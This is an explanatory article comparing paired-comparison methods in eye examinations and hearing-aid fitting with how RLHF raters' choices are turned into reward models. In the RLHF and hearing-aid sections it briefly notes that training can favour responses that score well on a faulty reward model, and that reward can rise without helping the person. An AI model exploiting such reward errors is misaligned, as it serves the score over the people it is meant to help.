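# What clinical "which is better" fitting procedures reveal about eliciting reliable human preferences

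## Choosing between two options in the clinic and in AI training

In a paired comparison, a person is given two options and says which is better. Optometrists use paired comparisons to find lens prescriptions, hearing researchers have used them for about half a century to compare hearing-aid settings, and AI developers collect them in bulk to train and rank chatbots. If the person must pick one option and cannot answer "no difference", the task is called a forced choice.

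During an eye examination, the patient looks at letters through an instrument that holds many lenses. The optometrist changes one lens and asks whether the view was clearer before or after. The optometrist adjusts the lens based on the answer and repeats the comparison until no change improves the view. This part of the examination is called subjective refraction, and it bases the prescription on the patient's answers.

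A hearing-aid fitting is less orderly. The audiologist uses a computer to raise or lower the amplification at some pitches and asks how the aids sound now, so the patient has to compare the present sound with their memory of the previous one. Often the only sound to judge is the clinician's voice, as Whitmer, Caswell-Midwinter and Naylor (2021) point out in *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments*. Formal comparisons between two recorded sounds are mostly done in research. In *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners*, Houben, Reinten and colleagues (2023) played thirty people versions of a noisy sentence that differed in how strongly a program had suppressed the background noise, and asked which they would prefer "for prolonged listening". Houben and colleagues note that clinics rarely make such comparisons because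 they take too long.

The third person is a rater, someone who compares or scores AI responses for training or evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgments on chatbot answers. Two models responded to a question about whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer.

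None of these three people gives a number. The optometrist has to work out a lens power from the choices, the audiologist an amount of amplification, and the developer a score. The choices also don't show people's reasons. The PRISM rater may have rewarded the right name, the fuller sentence or the modest advice at the end, and the record would be the same.

Patients choose for themselves between things they see or hear directly, whereas a rater in AI training usually chooses on behalf of strangers and may need facts that neither answer supplies. Clinical evidence is therefore most likely to apply to AI training when the rater has to notice a difference and remember the first option, and least likely to apply when the judgment requires knowledge.

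### Why people compare instead of naming a value

Patients cannot say which lens power they need. Most examinations start with an estimate from an autorefractor, a machine that measures the eye's focus without asking the patient anything. But according to *Evaluation of the Performance of Algorithm-Based Methods for Subjective Refraction*, this measures only the optics of the eye, while the patient's answers also reflect neural factors. Salah-Mabed, Péan and Gatinel (2026), in *Evaluation of a New Algorithm‐Based Approach in Subjective Refraction*, add that autorefractors tend to overstate short sight or understate long sight, and do not account for whether the correction feels comfortable with both eyes open.

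Hearing-aid users likewise know that voices sound thin or that cutlery is too loud, but they cannot say how many decibels to add or remove at 2,000 hertz.

In AI training, the missing value is a reward function, a rule that scores every possible response. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach simulated robots behaviours that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or specify, such as a backflip. It is unclear how to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, but a person can watch two short clips and say which comes closer, and about an hour of such answers was enough to teach it. The same argument applies to text because, as Liu and colleagues observe, comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

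Developers could instead ask raters to score each response separately. Lambert's *Lecture 8* contrasts rating a sentence about Paris from 1 to 5 with choosing the better of two sentences about Paris. A rater who gives a sentence a 4 has to decide what a 4 means and apply that standard consistently, which a comparison doesn't require. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people in some domains and just as useful for learning what they wanted.

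From a comparison, a developer learns which option won but not whether it was good. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer may be wrong, only less wrong than the alternative. A patient can likewise pick the clearer of two blurred views. The optometrist gets around this by comparing each chosen view with a new one.

The task designer also has to decide how to handle people who notice no difference. Whitmer and colleagues gave listeners buttons for "better", "worse" and "no difference". Houben and colleagues used a forced choice, and two further volunteers quit early, saying they could not hear any difference between the sounds. AI developers have used both approaches. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without a tie, the latter from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models. Christiano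 and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that the person could not compare.

When people with no preference are forced to choose, they guess, and a single guess looks the same as a preference. The analyst can tell the two apart only by repeating the question and checking whether the answers split about evenly, which indicates guessing.

### Lens powers, gains and formulas

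A lens prescription has three parts. The sphere is the power that acts equally in every direction, negative for short sight and positive for long sight. The cylinder is extra power in one direction only, which corrects astigmatism, a condition in which the eye's focus differs between directions. The axis is the angle of the cylinder. Optometrists measure sphere and cylinder in dioptres (D) and usually change them in steps of 0.25 D, working through the parts in a fixed sequence.

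Studies often reduce a prescription to its spherical equivalent, the sphere plus half the cylinder. A sphere of −2.00 D with a cylinder of −0.50 D has a spherical equivalent of −2.25 D. This number leaves out the axis, but it lets a researcher compare two prescriptions with one subtraction.

The basic quantity in a hearing aid is gain, the amplification in decibels (dB) that the aid applies at a given pitch. The audiologist first measures an audiogram, which records the softest sound the patient can hear at each of several pitches. A prescription formula then computes starting gains from the audiogram. Two widely used formulas are NAL-NL2 and DSL v5. According to *Machine Learning-Based Hearing Aid Fitting Personalization Using Clinical Fitting Data*, NAL-NL2 is designed to keep loudness comfortable and make speech as easy to understand as possible. Modern aids also apply compression, which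 gives quiet sounds more gain than loud ones. With a compression ratio of 2, a sound that gets 2 dB louder in the room gets only 1 dB louder in the ear.

The formulas rest on averages over many people. *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech-Shaped Noises* (Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer, 2019) describes them as a competent start that does not guarantee measurable benefit or a satisfied patient. The audiologist then fine-tunes the settings in software that allows steps of 1 dB or less. Much of this happens at later visits, where patients report from memory what went badly over days or weeks of wear (*Real-life and real-time hearing aid experiences*). *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* (Tasnim, Ni and colleagues, 2024) reports that there is no standard method for these adjustments. Several research groups have tried to develop one that uses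 paired comparisons to search the settings.

### From choices to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce responses that a model of human preferences scores highly. Developers usually start with a chatbot that has already learned to imitate answers written by people. They then take three steps:

1. They collect choices. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better.
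2. They fit a reward model. This second model reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, and training adjusts it until its numbers predict the raters' choices.
3. They train the chatbot against the reward model, so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The reward model is used because people are too slow to judge everything the learning system does. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. Their judgments covered less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest.

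To get from choices to numbers, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If response A has reward rA and response B has reward rB, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that raters will choose the Ramaphosa answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73% of the time. With equal rewards the prediction is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is about 95%.

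Fitting works in the opposite direction, estimating rewards from recorded choices. Each choice adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the Ramaphosa answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the other. Training adjusts the rewards to make the total penalty as small as possible. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A over B, the total is smallest when A's reward exceeds B's by almost exactly 1.

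Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The choices therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards, so the winner may still be a bad answer.

The formula also uses raters' consistency to estimate the gap in quality between two options, so the closer they are to an even split, the smaller the estimated gap. That is sensible if people waver because the options are close. But people also waver because they are tired, careless or have no view, and a 73% split looks the same whatever the cause. Christiano and colleagues made a rough allowance for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers favour the better option anyway, so under this assumption expected agreement cannot exceed 95%, however large the gap. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*,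 accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. They object that the formula cannot distinguish this person from one who has no preference, or from one whose answers follow the wording or the order of presentation.

Errors of this kind matter more in RLHF than in a table of survey results because the third step trains the chatbot to produce whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. Developers usually subtract a second penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point. This limits the damage from a faulty reward model but does not correct the model.

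*Personalization of Hearing Aid Compression by Human-In-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alamdari, Lobarinas and Kehtarnavaz, 2020) applied the same method to hearing aids. Five adults with mild to moderate hearing loss listened over the internet to 210 pairs of sentences in restaurant noise and said which they preferred, or that the two sounded the same. A reward model learned each listener's choices, and a second program searched for the compression settings that the model scored highest. In a final test on 60 sentences, the listeners preferred these settings nearly seven times as often as those from the DSL v5 formula.

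That is a large margin from a small experiment. In each of five pitch bands, the program could only keep the formula's compression ratio or multiply it by four, so listeners were comparing very mild compression with very strong compression, in the same kind of noise used in training. Nobody measured whether they understood more words. In a simulation before the human test, Alamdari and colleagues simulated a user who gave poor feedback. The reward model failed to learn what this user wanted, but the reward still rose during training. A rising reward shows that a system is scoring better on its reward model, but the person may be no better off.

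### Repeatability, bias and benefit

An answer can be repeatable, unbiased or beneficial without being the other two. It is repeatable if the same person, given the same pair again, chooses the same way. It is unbiased if nothing irrelevant, such as the order of the options or the lens the examiner started from, consistently pushes it in one direction. It is beneficial if following it helps the person see, hear or understand better.

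Salah-Mabed and colleagues compared two refractions for each of 107 patients, one by an expert optometrist and one by a system whose software dictated the questions. The two spherical equivalents differed by an average of 0.01 D, so the software had practically no bias relative to the expert. Agreement was looser for individual patients. The limits of agreement, the range expected to hold 95% of the differences, ran from −0.54 to +0.56 D, or about two lens steps either way. This spread combines the variability of both methods, so it does not measure the repeatability of either one alone. The comparison also could not reveal a bias that the expert and the software shared. The study left the question of whether patients were comfortable in the resulting glasses for later work.

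Repeating a comparison in the same order does not expose a bias toward the first or second sound. A listener who always picks the second sound will choose the same one each time the pair is repeated that way, and the other one whenever the order is reversed. To account for this, Houben and colleagues presented every pair of ten noise-reduction strengths in both orders and ran the whole set twice, for 180 comparisons per person. Collecting more answers reduces random error because guesses cancel out, but it does not remove a consistent bias and only makes the biased result more precise.

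A consistent bias can also come from how a rater interprets the question. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else, such as emotional support. The rater's answers may be perfectly consistent and still not measure what the developer meant.

Benefit is the hardest of the three to establish, because the evidence has to come from outside the comparison. Tasnim and colleagues describe a study in which twenty people with hearing loss compared two gain settings. The settings did equally well overall, but listeners favoured one for understanding speech and the other for comfort. Which setting is better for someone depends on how they spend the day. In eye care, even an accurate measurement can make a bad prescription. Salah-Mabed and colleagues describe a 26-year-old patient who had never worn glasses and measured about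 +4 D in each eye. The system's report included a warning against prescribing the full correction at once, since the patient would probably not have tolerated it.

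## How an eye examination turns lens choices into a prescription

Subjective refraction follows a fixed order because each step depends on the one before. *Subjective Refraction Instruction*, Wilkinson's training lecture from the University of Iowa, starts with an instrument's measurement of the eye. The examiner then blurs the patient's vision on purpose, finds the sphere, refines the cylinder, checks the sphere again and balances the two eyes. The examiner asks "Which is clearer, one or two?" mainly in the middle of this sequence, after steps that help make the answer usable.

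### From a measurement to a first sphere

The starting value comes from an autorefractor or from retinoscopy, in which the examiner sweeps a light across the pupil and watches how the reflection moves. The examiner can also use the patient's old glasses, but Wilkinson calls this the least desirable option because they give no objective information about the eye's current state.

The examiner sets this value in a phoropter, the instrument that holds the lenses, then covers the left eye and adds about +0.75 D of sphere. The patient should now be able to read one or two fewer lines of the letter chart. Optometrists call this fogging, and they use it to relax the eye's own focusing. A young eye can focus harder to compensate for a test lens with too much minus power, so the letters stay sharp and the patient can answer every question honestly but still get the wrong glasses. Extra plus power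 moves the focus in front of the retina, where focusing harder only increases the blur, so the eye relaxes. StatPearls, an online medical reference, warns that +0.75 D may be too little for people with a lot of hidden long sight. If the patient can still read almost as far down the chart as before, the examiner adds more plus power.

The examiner then removes the plus power in steps of 0.25 D while the patient reads. Each step should let the patient read about one more line. When a step only makes the letters look smaller and darker, the examiner puts that 0.25 D back. This leaves the most plus power, or the least minus power, that still gives the patient's best acuity, meaning the smallest letters they can read.

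The rule sometimes overrides what the patient prefers. Patients often like extra minus power because it makes the chart look darker, which they can mistake for better, so an examiner who relied only on "better" or "worse" would keep adding it. Wilkinson tells examiners to add minus power only when it improves vision.

### A cross-cylinder test in numbers

An eye with astigmatism focuses light at two distances instead of one. Midway between them, the blur is round and at its smallest, and is called the circle of least confusion. The examiner sets the sphere first because this circle has to fall on the retina while the cylinder is tested. *Retinal Image Simulation of Subjective Refraction Techniques* (Perches, Collados and Ares, 2016) computed what a patient would see with the circle on the retina and away from it. With the circle on the retina, it was easy to find the cylinder at which two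 test views of a line of letters were equally blurred. With the circle elsewhere, no cylinder made them equal, and the result depended on who judged the pictures. The simulated eye had almost no optical irregularities apart from ordinary astigmatism, and the circle is harder to place in eyes that have more.

The testing tool is the Jackson cross-cylinder, a weak lens that combines a plus cylinder with a minus cylinder of equal power at right angles to it. A white dot marks the plus axis and a red dot marks the minus axis. Flipping the lens swaps the positions of the two axes.

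Suppose the phoropter now holds a sphere of −2.00 D and a cylinder of +1.00 D at 90 degrees. (The same lens can be written with a plus or a minus cylinder, and Wilkinson uses plus.) With a cylinder this strong, the examiner refines the axis before the power. Below 1.00 D, the examiner refines the power first, because the instrument may have picked up a small cylinder that the patient does not need, and the examiner could then search the full circle for an axis that does not exist.

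To find the axis, the examiner places the dots 45 degrees to either side of the starting axis of 90 degrees. With a cross-cylinder of ±0.25 D, the two views are equivalent to turning the patient's cylinder about 13 degrees one way or the other. The patient picks the clearer view, and the examiner turns the axis 15 degrees towards the white dot in that view, for example to 105. If the next answer points the other way, the examiner goes back 10 degrees, to 95. After further reversals, the examiner moves 5 degrees, to 100, and then 3 degrees, to 97, where the views look alike and the examiner stops. The steps shrink only after a reversal, so the examiner reaches the right axis quickly even when the starting axis is far off. For cylinders above 2.00 D the first step is 5 degrees, because even a small rotation of a strong cylinder causes noticeable blur.

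For the power, the examiner turns the cross-cylinder so that a dot lies on the axis. Lens 1 now takes 0.50 D off the cylinder and lens 2 adds 0.50 D. Each also shifts the sphere by 0.25 D in the opposite direction, which keeps the spherical equivalent the same and the circle of least confusion on the retina. If the patient's eye really needs a cylinder of +1.25 D, the test goes like this:

| Sphere / cylinder in place | View with lens 1 | View with lens 2 | Clearer view | Examiner's response |
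|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.00 / +1.00 | −1.75 / +0.50 | −2.25 / +1.50 | Lens 2 | Add 0.50 D of cylinder, take 0.25 D off the sphere |
| −2.25 / +1.50 | −2.00 / +1.00 | −2.50 / +2.00 | Lens 1 | Take 0.25 D off the cylinder |
| −2.25 / +1.25 | −2.00 / +0.75 | −2.50 / +1.75 | No difference | Stop |

The second answer is a reversal, so the examiner halves the step. The examiner leaves the sphere unchanged this time because the matching correction would be 0.125 D, half the usual lens step. Some patients never say "no difference" but alternate between two neighbouring powers. The examiner stops there too, aiming for the least cylinder that gives the clearest vision.

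In the last row, both views are wrong by half a dioptre of cylinder, in opposite directions. The right value lies midway between them, so the patient has found it when the two look the same. Wilkinson (2016), in *Plus Cylinder Subjective Refraction Techniques for Technicians*, notes that this must seem odd to patients, because the examiner keeps asking which view is better while trying to make the two identical, and the choices get harder as the prescription gets closer to correct. Wilkinson advises telling patients beforehand that neither view will be perfectly clear and that it is fine to think the two look about the same.

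A developer learns less from a tie between two chatbot answers than an examiner learns from a tie between two lenses. The tie suggests that the answers deserve similar scores, but it doesn't show where a better answer would be, because nobody has placed the two at equal distances on either side of one.

### The red-green check and the balance between the eyes

If the cylinder has changed by at least 0.50 D or the axis by at least 10 degrees, the examiner fogs the eye again and repeats the search for the sphere. In the example, neither has changed that much.

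Many examiners also check the sphere with the red-green test, in which the patient looks at black letters on red and green backgrounds. The eye bends green light more than red, so green focuses about 0.25 D in front of yellow and red about 0.25 D behind it. If the letters on red look blacker, the overall focus is too far forward and the examiner adds −0.25 D. If the letters on green look blacker, the examiner adds +0.25 D. Wilkinson insists on the word "blacker" because some patients prefer red and will keep choosing it if asked which side looks better.

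Many people see red and green as equally clear through more than one lens. In *Can the Red-Green Duochrome Test Be Used*, Gantz, Schrader and colleagues (2015) changed the sphere in front of 26 eyes and recorded the last lens at which red was clearer and the first at which green was. With the full correction in place, the two lenses were 0.63 D apart on average, and 2.00 D apart in one eye. The examiner's stopping point within that range therefore depends on the direction of approach. The protocol in *Theoretical derivation and clinical validation of the resolution limit of human eye* fixes the direction. If the patient first sees green more clearly, the examiner adds +0.75 D to make red clearer, then adds minus power in steps until the two sides first look equally clear.

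After repeating the routine on the left eye, the examiner balances the two eyes, which works only if both see about equally well. The examiner fogs both eyes, covers them in turn and asks which sees the chart more clearly, "eye one" or "eye two". The examiner adds another +0.25 D to the clearer eye and repeats the comparison until the eyes match or the dominant eye sees slightly better. Without the fog, the dominant eye would take over and the other could end up with too much minus power. The examiner then removes the fog from both eyes together in steps of 0.25 D, continuing only as long as the patient reads more letters.

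Wilkinson also recommends putting the new prescription in a trial frame and having the patient walk around the office. The patient can then judge whether the change makes a practical difference, which comparing two blurred views cannot show.

### The safeguards, and how far optometrists use them

The examiner can check the patient's answers against the objective starting measurement. Wilkinson describes a patient whose eye measures 1.00 D of cylinder but whose answers have raised the correction to 2.00 D and still favor more. The examiner should conclude that the cross-cylinder is not working for this patient, put it away and adjust the cylinder directly. Such a mismatch could arise if the patient always picked the second lens and the examiner always showed the stronger cylinder second.

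Approaching the answer from both sides guards against stopping too early. The cross-cylinder test does this through its reversals. For the sphere, the protocol in *Age‐Related Clinical Agreement Between Noncycloplegic Autorefraction and Subjective Refraction* deliberately checks both too much minus power and too much plus. Reading letters is a different kind of protection because it tests what the patient can do. Even patients who are mistaken about which view is better cannot easily name letters they are unable to see. A rater comparing two chatbot answers has an equivalent only when the task has a result that someone can check.

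Optometrists do not always use these safeguards fully. Starting from an objective measurement, for example, protects the patient only if the examiner then tests it. Beesley, Davey and Elliott (2025), in *Subjective refraction and prescribing styles used by UK optometrists*, gave 204 optometrists descriptions of imaginary patients and asked what they would do. For a patient whose objective measurement had moved the cylinder axis by 20 degrees, 39% said they would make a single change to the axis and prescribe the result. Nearly three quarters of this group used an autorefractor, and Beesley and colleagues suspect that some optometrists trust the machine too much.

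The letter check was even weaker. Beesley and colleagues estimate that at least 93% of respondents did not find the smallest letters a young adult could read, mostly because their charts lacked letters that small. A healthy young patient can lose a line of acuity and still read every letter on such a chart, so the examiner misses the loss.

This also makes the plus-power rule riskier. Most respondents (91%) had learned at university to "push the plus". One imaginary patient, a 35-year-old, saw well at a distance but felt some tiredness when reading, and the objective measurement had risen by +0.50 D. For this patient, 28% would start from the full increase and prescribe it, and almost none of them mentioned a further check. Too much plus power blurs distant objects, and only a good acuity measurement would reveal it. Some optometrists may do more in the examination room than they wrote on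 the questionnaire. Still, these habits match errors that Beesley and colleagues had earlier found behind spectacles that patients returned.

### Software or the patient in charge

If the routine is a set of rules, software can apply it. *Evaluation of the Performance of Algorithm-Based Methods for Subjective Refraction* compared two such programs with the standard method in 68 people aged 18 to 40. All three refractions used the same phoropter and started from the same objective measurement. In the standard method, the examiner chose each lens change, in steps of 0.25 D. With the programs, the examiner only entered the patient's answers, and the software changed sphere and cylinder together in steps of 0.10 D. Only one of the programs began by fogging the eye.

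| | Standard method | Program with fogging | Program without fogging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean spherical equivalent | −1.12 D | −1.07 D | −1.30 D |
| Mean time | 9.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

Acuity did not differ significantly between the methods. Individual prescriptions differed much more than the averages did. Between the standard method and the program with fogging, the limits of agreement ran from about −0.8 to +0.9 D, which is more than three lens steps in either direction. Some of this spread may come from ordinary variation in patients' answers. The trial's conclusion was that a clinician might still need to refine the sphere at the end.

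The program without fogging was the fastest and gave about 0.2 D more minus power than the other two methods. The difference in power was not statistically significant, but it was in the direction that fogging theory predicts.

The newer system that Salah-Mabed and colleagues tested produced results closer to its human expert's, with limits of about two lens steps either way. Its designers did not prioritize speed. The software uses a database of more than 500 patient profiles and checks for abnormal answers, which may come from a misunderstanding, an equipment fault or an eye disease such as cataract.

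*Exploring the do-it-yourself approach in subjective refraction* (Salvador-Roger, Esteve-Taboada and colleagues, 2025) describes a refraction without the question "one or two?" Instead, 66 participants turned the dials of two adjustable lenses themselves until the image stopped improving. The mean spherical equivalent was within 0.03 D of a traditional refraction, with limits of agreement of ±0.64 D. A first attempt took 222 seconds, compared with 246 for the traditional method. An optometrist still supervised, set a blurred starting point of +1.00 D and told participants to concentrate on recognising letters instead of judging sharpness alone. So on average people can reach the same prescription without paired comparisons, provided the other safeguards stay in place.

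In a follow-up study, *Optometrist-guided versus self-driven subjective refraction using tunable optics* (Salvador-Roger, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026), an optometrist guided people through the same procedure with the same lenses. The guided results were about 0.1 D more positive, a difference smaller than one ordinary lens step. Salvador-Roger and colleagues attribute it to better control of the eye's focusing.

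### The Optometrist Algorithm

In 2017, engineers at Google and physicists at the fusion company Tri Alpha Energy published a search method named after the eye examination. Tri Alpha's machine smashed together two blobs of plasma, a gas of charged particles, and held the merged blob for up to 10 milliseconds. According to Baltz (2017), in *So there I was, firing a megawatt plasma collider at work*, ordinary optimisation did not suit the machine because it had more than 1,000 controls, the team could fire it only once every eight minutes, and even the physicists disagreed about what a good plasma was. They had no formula to maximise, much as Christiano and colleagues had none for a backflip.

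The team first combined the controls into at most about 30 settings. Each day began with repeats of a few recent shots, and an expert chose the best as the reference. The software then took a step from the reference in a random direction, changing many settings at once. A few steps were very large, and the software adjusted the typical step size so that the expert would accept about a third of the new settings.

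After each shot, the expert compared its measurements with those of the reference shot. If the new shot was better or "about the same", it became the new reference. An optometrist would stop at "about the same", because the right cylinder lies between the two lenses. The plasma team had no reason to expect a single best setting between two shots, and accepting ties kept the search from getting stuck at a setting that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

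The main campaign took seven days of experiments and 150 shots. The team was trying to keep the plasma stable for longer when the operator noticed brief rises in its total energy and started pursuing those instead. This led to settings at which the plasma gained energy for about 2 milliseconds because the particle beams heated it faster than it cooled. The machine had never done this before, and two repeats three days later showed the same behaviour. Baltz argues that an automatic search would have had trouble finding it, since the rise was not necessarily expected and would have been hard to write into a formula. That is plausible, but the team did not report trying another search method on the same machine, so the result does not show how much the experts' choices contributed and how much the random steps did.

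Random steps could also have damaged the machine. The expert could reject a shot with excellent plasma if, for example, the electrode current had been far too high, and the search then went back to the previous reference. Some hazards became visible only after the machine had fired, so this did not prevent the first dangerous shot. But because the method used the expert rather than a reward model, a person looked at the measurements from each new setting before the search could build on it.

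## How hearing-aid settings are searched by paired comparison

An audiologist starts with the gains from a prescription formula, much as an optometrist starts with an autorefractor reading. One early formula, Lybarger's half-gain rule, set the gain at middle and high pitches to half the hearing loss, according to Hearing Review's *A Patient Adjusted Fine Tuning Approach for Optimizing the Hearing Aid* (2011). A patient with a 50 dB loss at 2,000 Hz would get 25 dB of gain there. The rule gave less gain at low pitches, where strong amplification can drown out higher sounds.

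Formulas often prescribe settings close to what the patient would choose. Ching, Hill and colleagues (1999), in *Clinical use of paired comparisons to evaluate hearing aid fitting*, tested NAL-RP, an older relative of NAL-NL2, in children with severe or profound hearing loss. Each child compared speech amplified by the formula with versions that had more low-pitch gain, or less low-pitch and more high-pitch gain. If no alternative made speech easier to understand, the formula's setting was kept. In 32 of 34 ears, the preferred balance between pitches was within 6 dB per octave of the formula. That margin is wide, since 6 dB per octave adds up to 18 dB between 500 and 4,000 Hz. The children also used 3 dB more gain on average than the formula prescribed.

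Clinicians adjust the gains further because a formula accounts for the patient's hearing loss but not their taste. van de Laar and de Vries (2016), in *A Probabilistic Modeling Approach to Hearing Loss Compensation*, call the formula's result a "first-fit" and say that about 20% of patients are dissatisfied with how their aids sound. They add that there is no standard rule for how quickly an aid should change its gain when the sound level changes, so manufacturers use their own.

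Since patients cannot name the gain they need, the audiologist must interpret their complaints. In *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison*, Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues (2021) note that the result depends heavily on the clinician's experience and on how clearly the complaint points to a particular control. For noise reduction, Houben and colleagues cite a survey of 251 audiologists in which 58% used the manufacturer's default and 38% relied on their own expertise. A paired-comparison search replaces this guesswork with a rule that uses each answer to choose the next setting.

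### Comparing every pair, and knock-out tournaments

The most thorough search compares every setting with every other. With S settings, this takes S(S − 1)/2 comparisons. In *Relating hearing loss and executive functions to hearing aid users' preference*, participants compared six settings, which make 15 pairs, at three levels of background noise. The researchers swapped the two settings' buttons between rounds to offset any bias towards one button.

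Comparing every pair of settings produces a full ranking, and one careless answer does little harm because each setting appears in several comparisons. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of settings. Five levels of low-pitch gain and five of high-pitch gain make 25 settings and 300 pairs. *Efficient Personalization of Amplification in Hearing Aids via Multiband Bayesian Machine Learning* (Ni, Lobarinas and Kehtarnavaz, 2024) uses eight levels in each of five pitch bands, which makes 32,768 settings and about 537 million pairs.

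A knock-out tournament is much shorter. The loser of each comparison drops out, so finding a winner among 25 settings takes 24 comparisons. But one mistaken choice can eliminate the best setting. In a double-elimination tournament, a setting drops out only after two losses, which roughly doubles the number of comparisons.

Tournaments also don't use information about how the settings relate to each other. If a listener finds 5 dB of extra treble harsh, 10 dB will probably sound worse, but a tournament may still test it.

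### The modified simplex procedure

The modified simplex procedure uses these relations by moving across a grid of settings in small steps. According to Houben and Dreschler's *Interactive fitting of hearing aids* (2007), Levitt and colleagues introduced it to hearing-aid fitting in 1986, which was the first use of a mathematical optimisation method for this purpose. Most later versions varied two gains, one for low pitches and one for high. Kuk and Pape (1992) used steps of about 5 dB and repeated every comparison three times to make the outcome more reliable.

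Franck, Dreschler and Lyzenga (2004), in *Methodological aspects of an adaptive multidirectional pattern search to optimize speech perception*, set out rules for an extended version with three controls. With two controls, the listener compares the current setting in each round with one neighbour that differs in low-pitch gain and one that differs in high-pitch gain. If the listener prefers only one neighbour, it becomes the current setting. If the listener prefers both, both changes are applied, which moves the search diagonally. If the listener prefers the current setting to a neighbour, that control stays where it is and the next round tests the opposite direction, which counts as a reversal.

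Suppose a listener's favourite setting has 5 dB less low-pitch gain and 10 dB more high-pitch gain than the formula gives. The search starts at the formula's setting, written as (0, 0), and first tries more gain on both controls. It stops when each control has reversed direction at least three times, the minimum that Houben and Dreschler required.

| Round | Current setting (low, high) | Low-pitch neighbour | High-pitch neighbour | Reversals so far (low, high) | Next setting |
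|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (+5, 0) loses | (0, +5) wins | 1, 0 | (0, +5) |
| 2 | (0, +5) | (−5, +5) wins | (0, +10) wins | 1, 0 | (−5, +10) |
| 3 | (−5, +10) | (−10, +10) loses | (−5, +15) loses | 2, 1 | No change |
| 4 | (−5, +10) | (0, +10) loses | (−5, +5) loses | 3, 2 | No change |
| 5 | (−5, +10) | (−10, +10) loses | (−5, +15) loses | 4, 3 | Stop |

The search finds the favourite after four comparisons and uses the other six to check it from both sides, much as the cross-cylinder test does. A wrong answer in round 1 would have sent the search the wrong way at first, but it could have recovered because it never eliminates a setting.

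The procedure assumes that the listener's liking rises towards a single best setting and that changing one control by one step is enough to detect the rise. These assumptions can fail when the controls interact. A listener may dislike extra bass alone and extra treble alone but enjoy both together. The search would then stay at the current setting, because the listener prefers it to adding either one alone.

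Houben and Dreschler found signs of such an interaction. They ran one search with separate bass and treble controls and another with controls for overall volume and for the balance between bass and treble. Both searches could reach the same settings, but the listeners with hearing loss ended with more gain when they adjusted bass and treble separately.

### How the simplex procedure worked with real listeners

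The early two-control versions gave largely consistent results. About 80% of Kuk and Pape's listeners chose nearly the same setting when they repeated the search. Stelmachowicz, Lewis and Carney also used an adaptive paired-comparison search in *Preferred hearing-aid frequency responses in simulated listening environments*, and results from repeated runs had an average standard deviation below 3 dB.

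Franck and colleagues got weaker results when they searched the settings of three sound-processing programs at once, one for noise reduction and two that reshaped the sound of speech. Seven people with normal hearing took part. The search began with steps of four levels and gradually halved them, but enlarged a step again if the listener could hear no difference. It ended when it had reached the same setting three times, when one setting had won more than six comparisons, or when the listener had made 54 comparisons.

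For six of the seven listeners, at least half of the searches ended close together. The seventh listener's end points were almost as scattered as random ones. Two listeners had a second group of end points comparable to the first, so the assumption of a single peak did not hold for them.

Franck and colleagues suggest two reasons why earlier studies did better. First, listeners in those studies could switch freely between two settings during continuous speech, whereas Franck's listeners heard one short sentence after another and had partly forgotten the first by the end of the second. Second, Franck and colleagues matched the sounds for loudness. Listeners in the earlier studies could use loudness differences as a cue, which made the task easier but also let loudness decide the result.

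Step size also mattered. When Franck and colleagues raised the smallest step from one level to two or three, repeated searches gave more consistent results, but those results were farther from the listener's average favourite. Smaller steps can locate a favourite more precisely, but only if the listener can hear the difference each step makes.

Houben and Dreschler tried to solve this problem by testing whether listeners could hear each difference before asking for a preference. The listener heard three samples, two of them identical, and had to find the odd one out. A correct answer led to the preference question and a smaller step next time, and a wrong answer led to a larger step. A search with two controls took about five minutes, compared with more than 20 minutes for Kuk and Pape's search.

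The faster method did not work well enough for clinical use. The gains from repeated searches varied by 5 to 6 dB, and listeners with hearing loss could tell the final setting from the starting one in only 65% of cases. When they could, they preferred the final setting 60% of the time, and those preferred settings had more gain than the starting ones. Houben and Dreschler think the odd-one-out task partly explains the poor results, because a listener whose attention lapsed during a four-second sample could miss an audible difference.

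A successful search may also improve little on the formula's settings. In *An examination of the practicality of the simplex procedure* (2000), most listeners chose more low-pitch gain than the NAL-R formula prescribed, but only two of seven understood speech better in daily life with the setting they chose.

### Gaussian processes: estimating the whole preference function

The simplex procedure stores its position and directions but makes little use of older answers. Newer methods use every answer to estimate how much the listener likes each setting, including settings the listener has never heard. Ni and colleagues represent this liking by a function f(x), where x is a change in gain from the formula's value and a higher f means the listener likes the setting more.

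Before the listener answers anything, f follows a Gaussian process. This means that the values of f at any group of settings have a joint normal distribution. Ni and colleagues set its mean to zero and the covariance between two settings to

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2λ))

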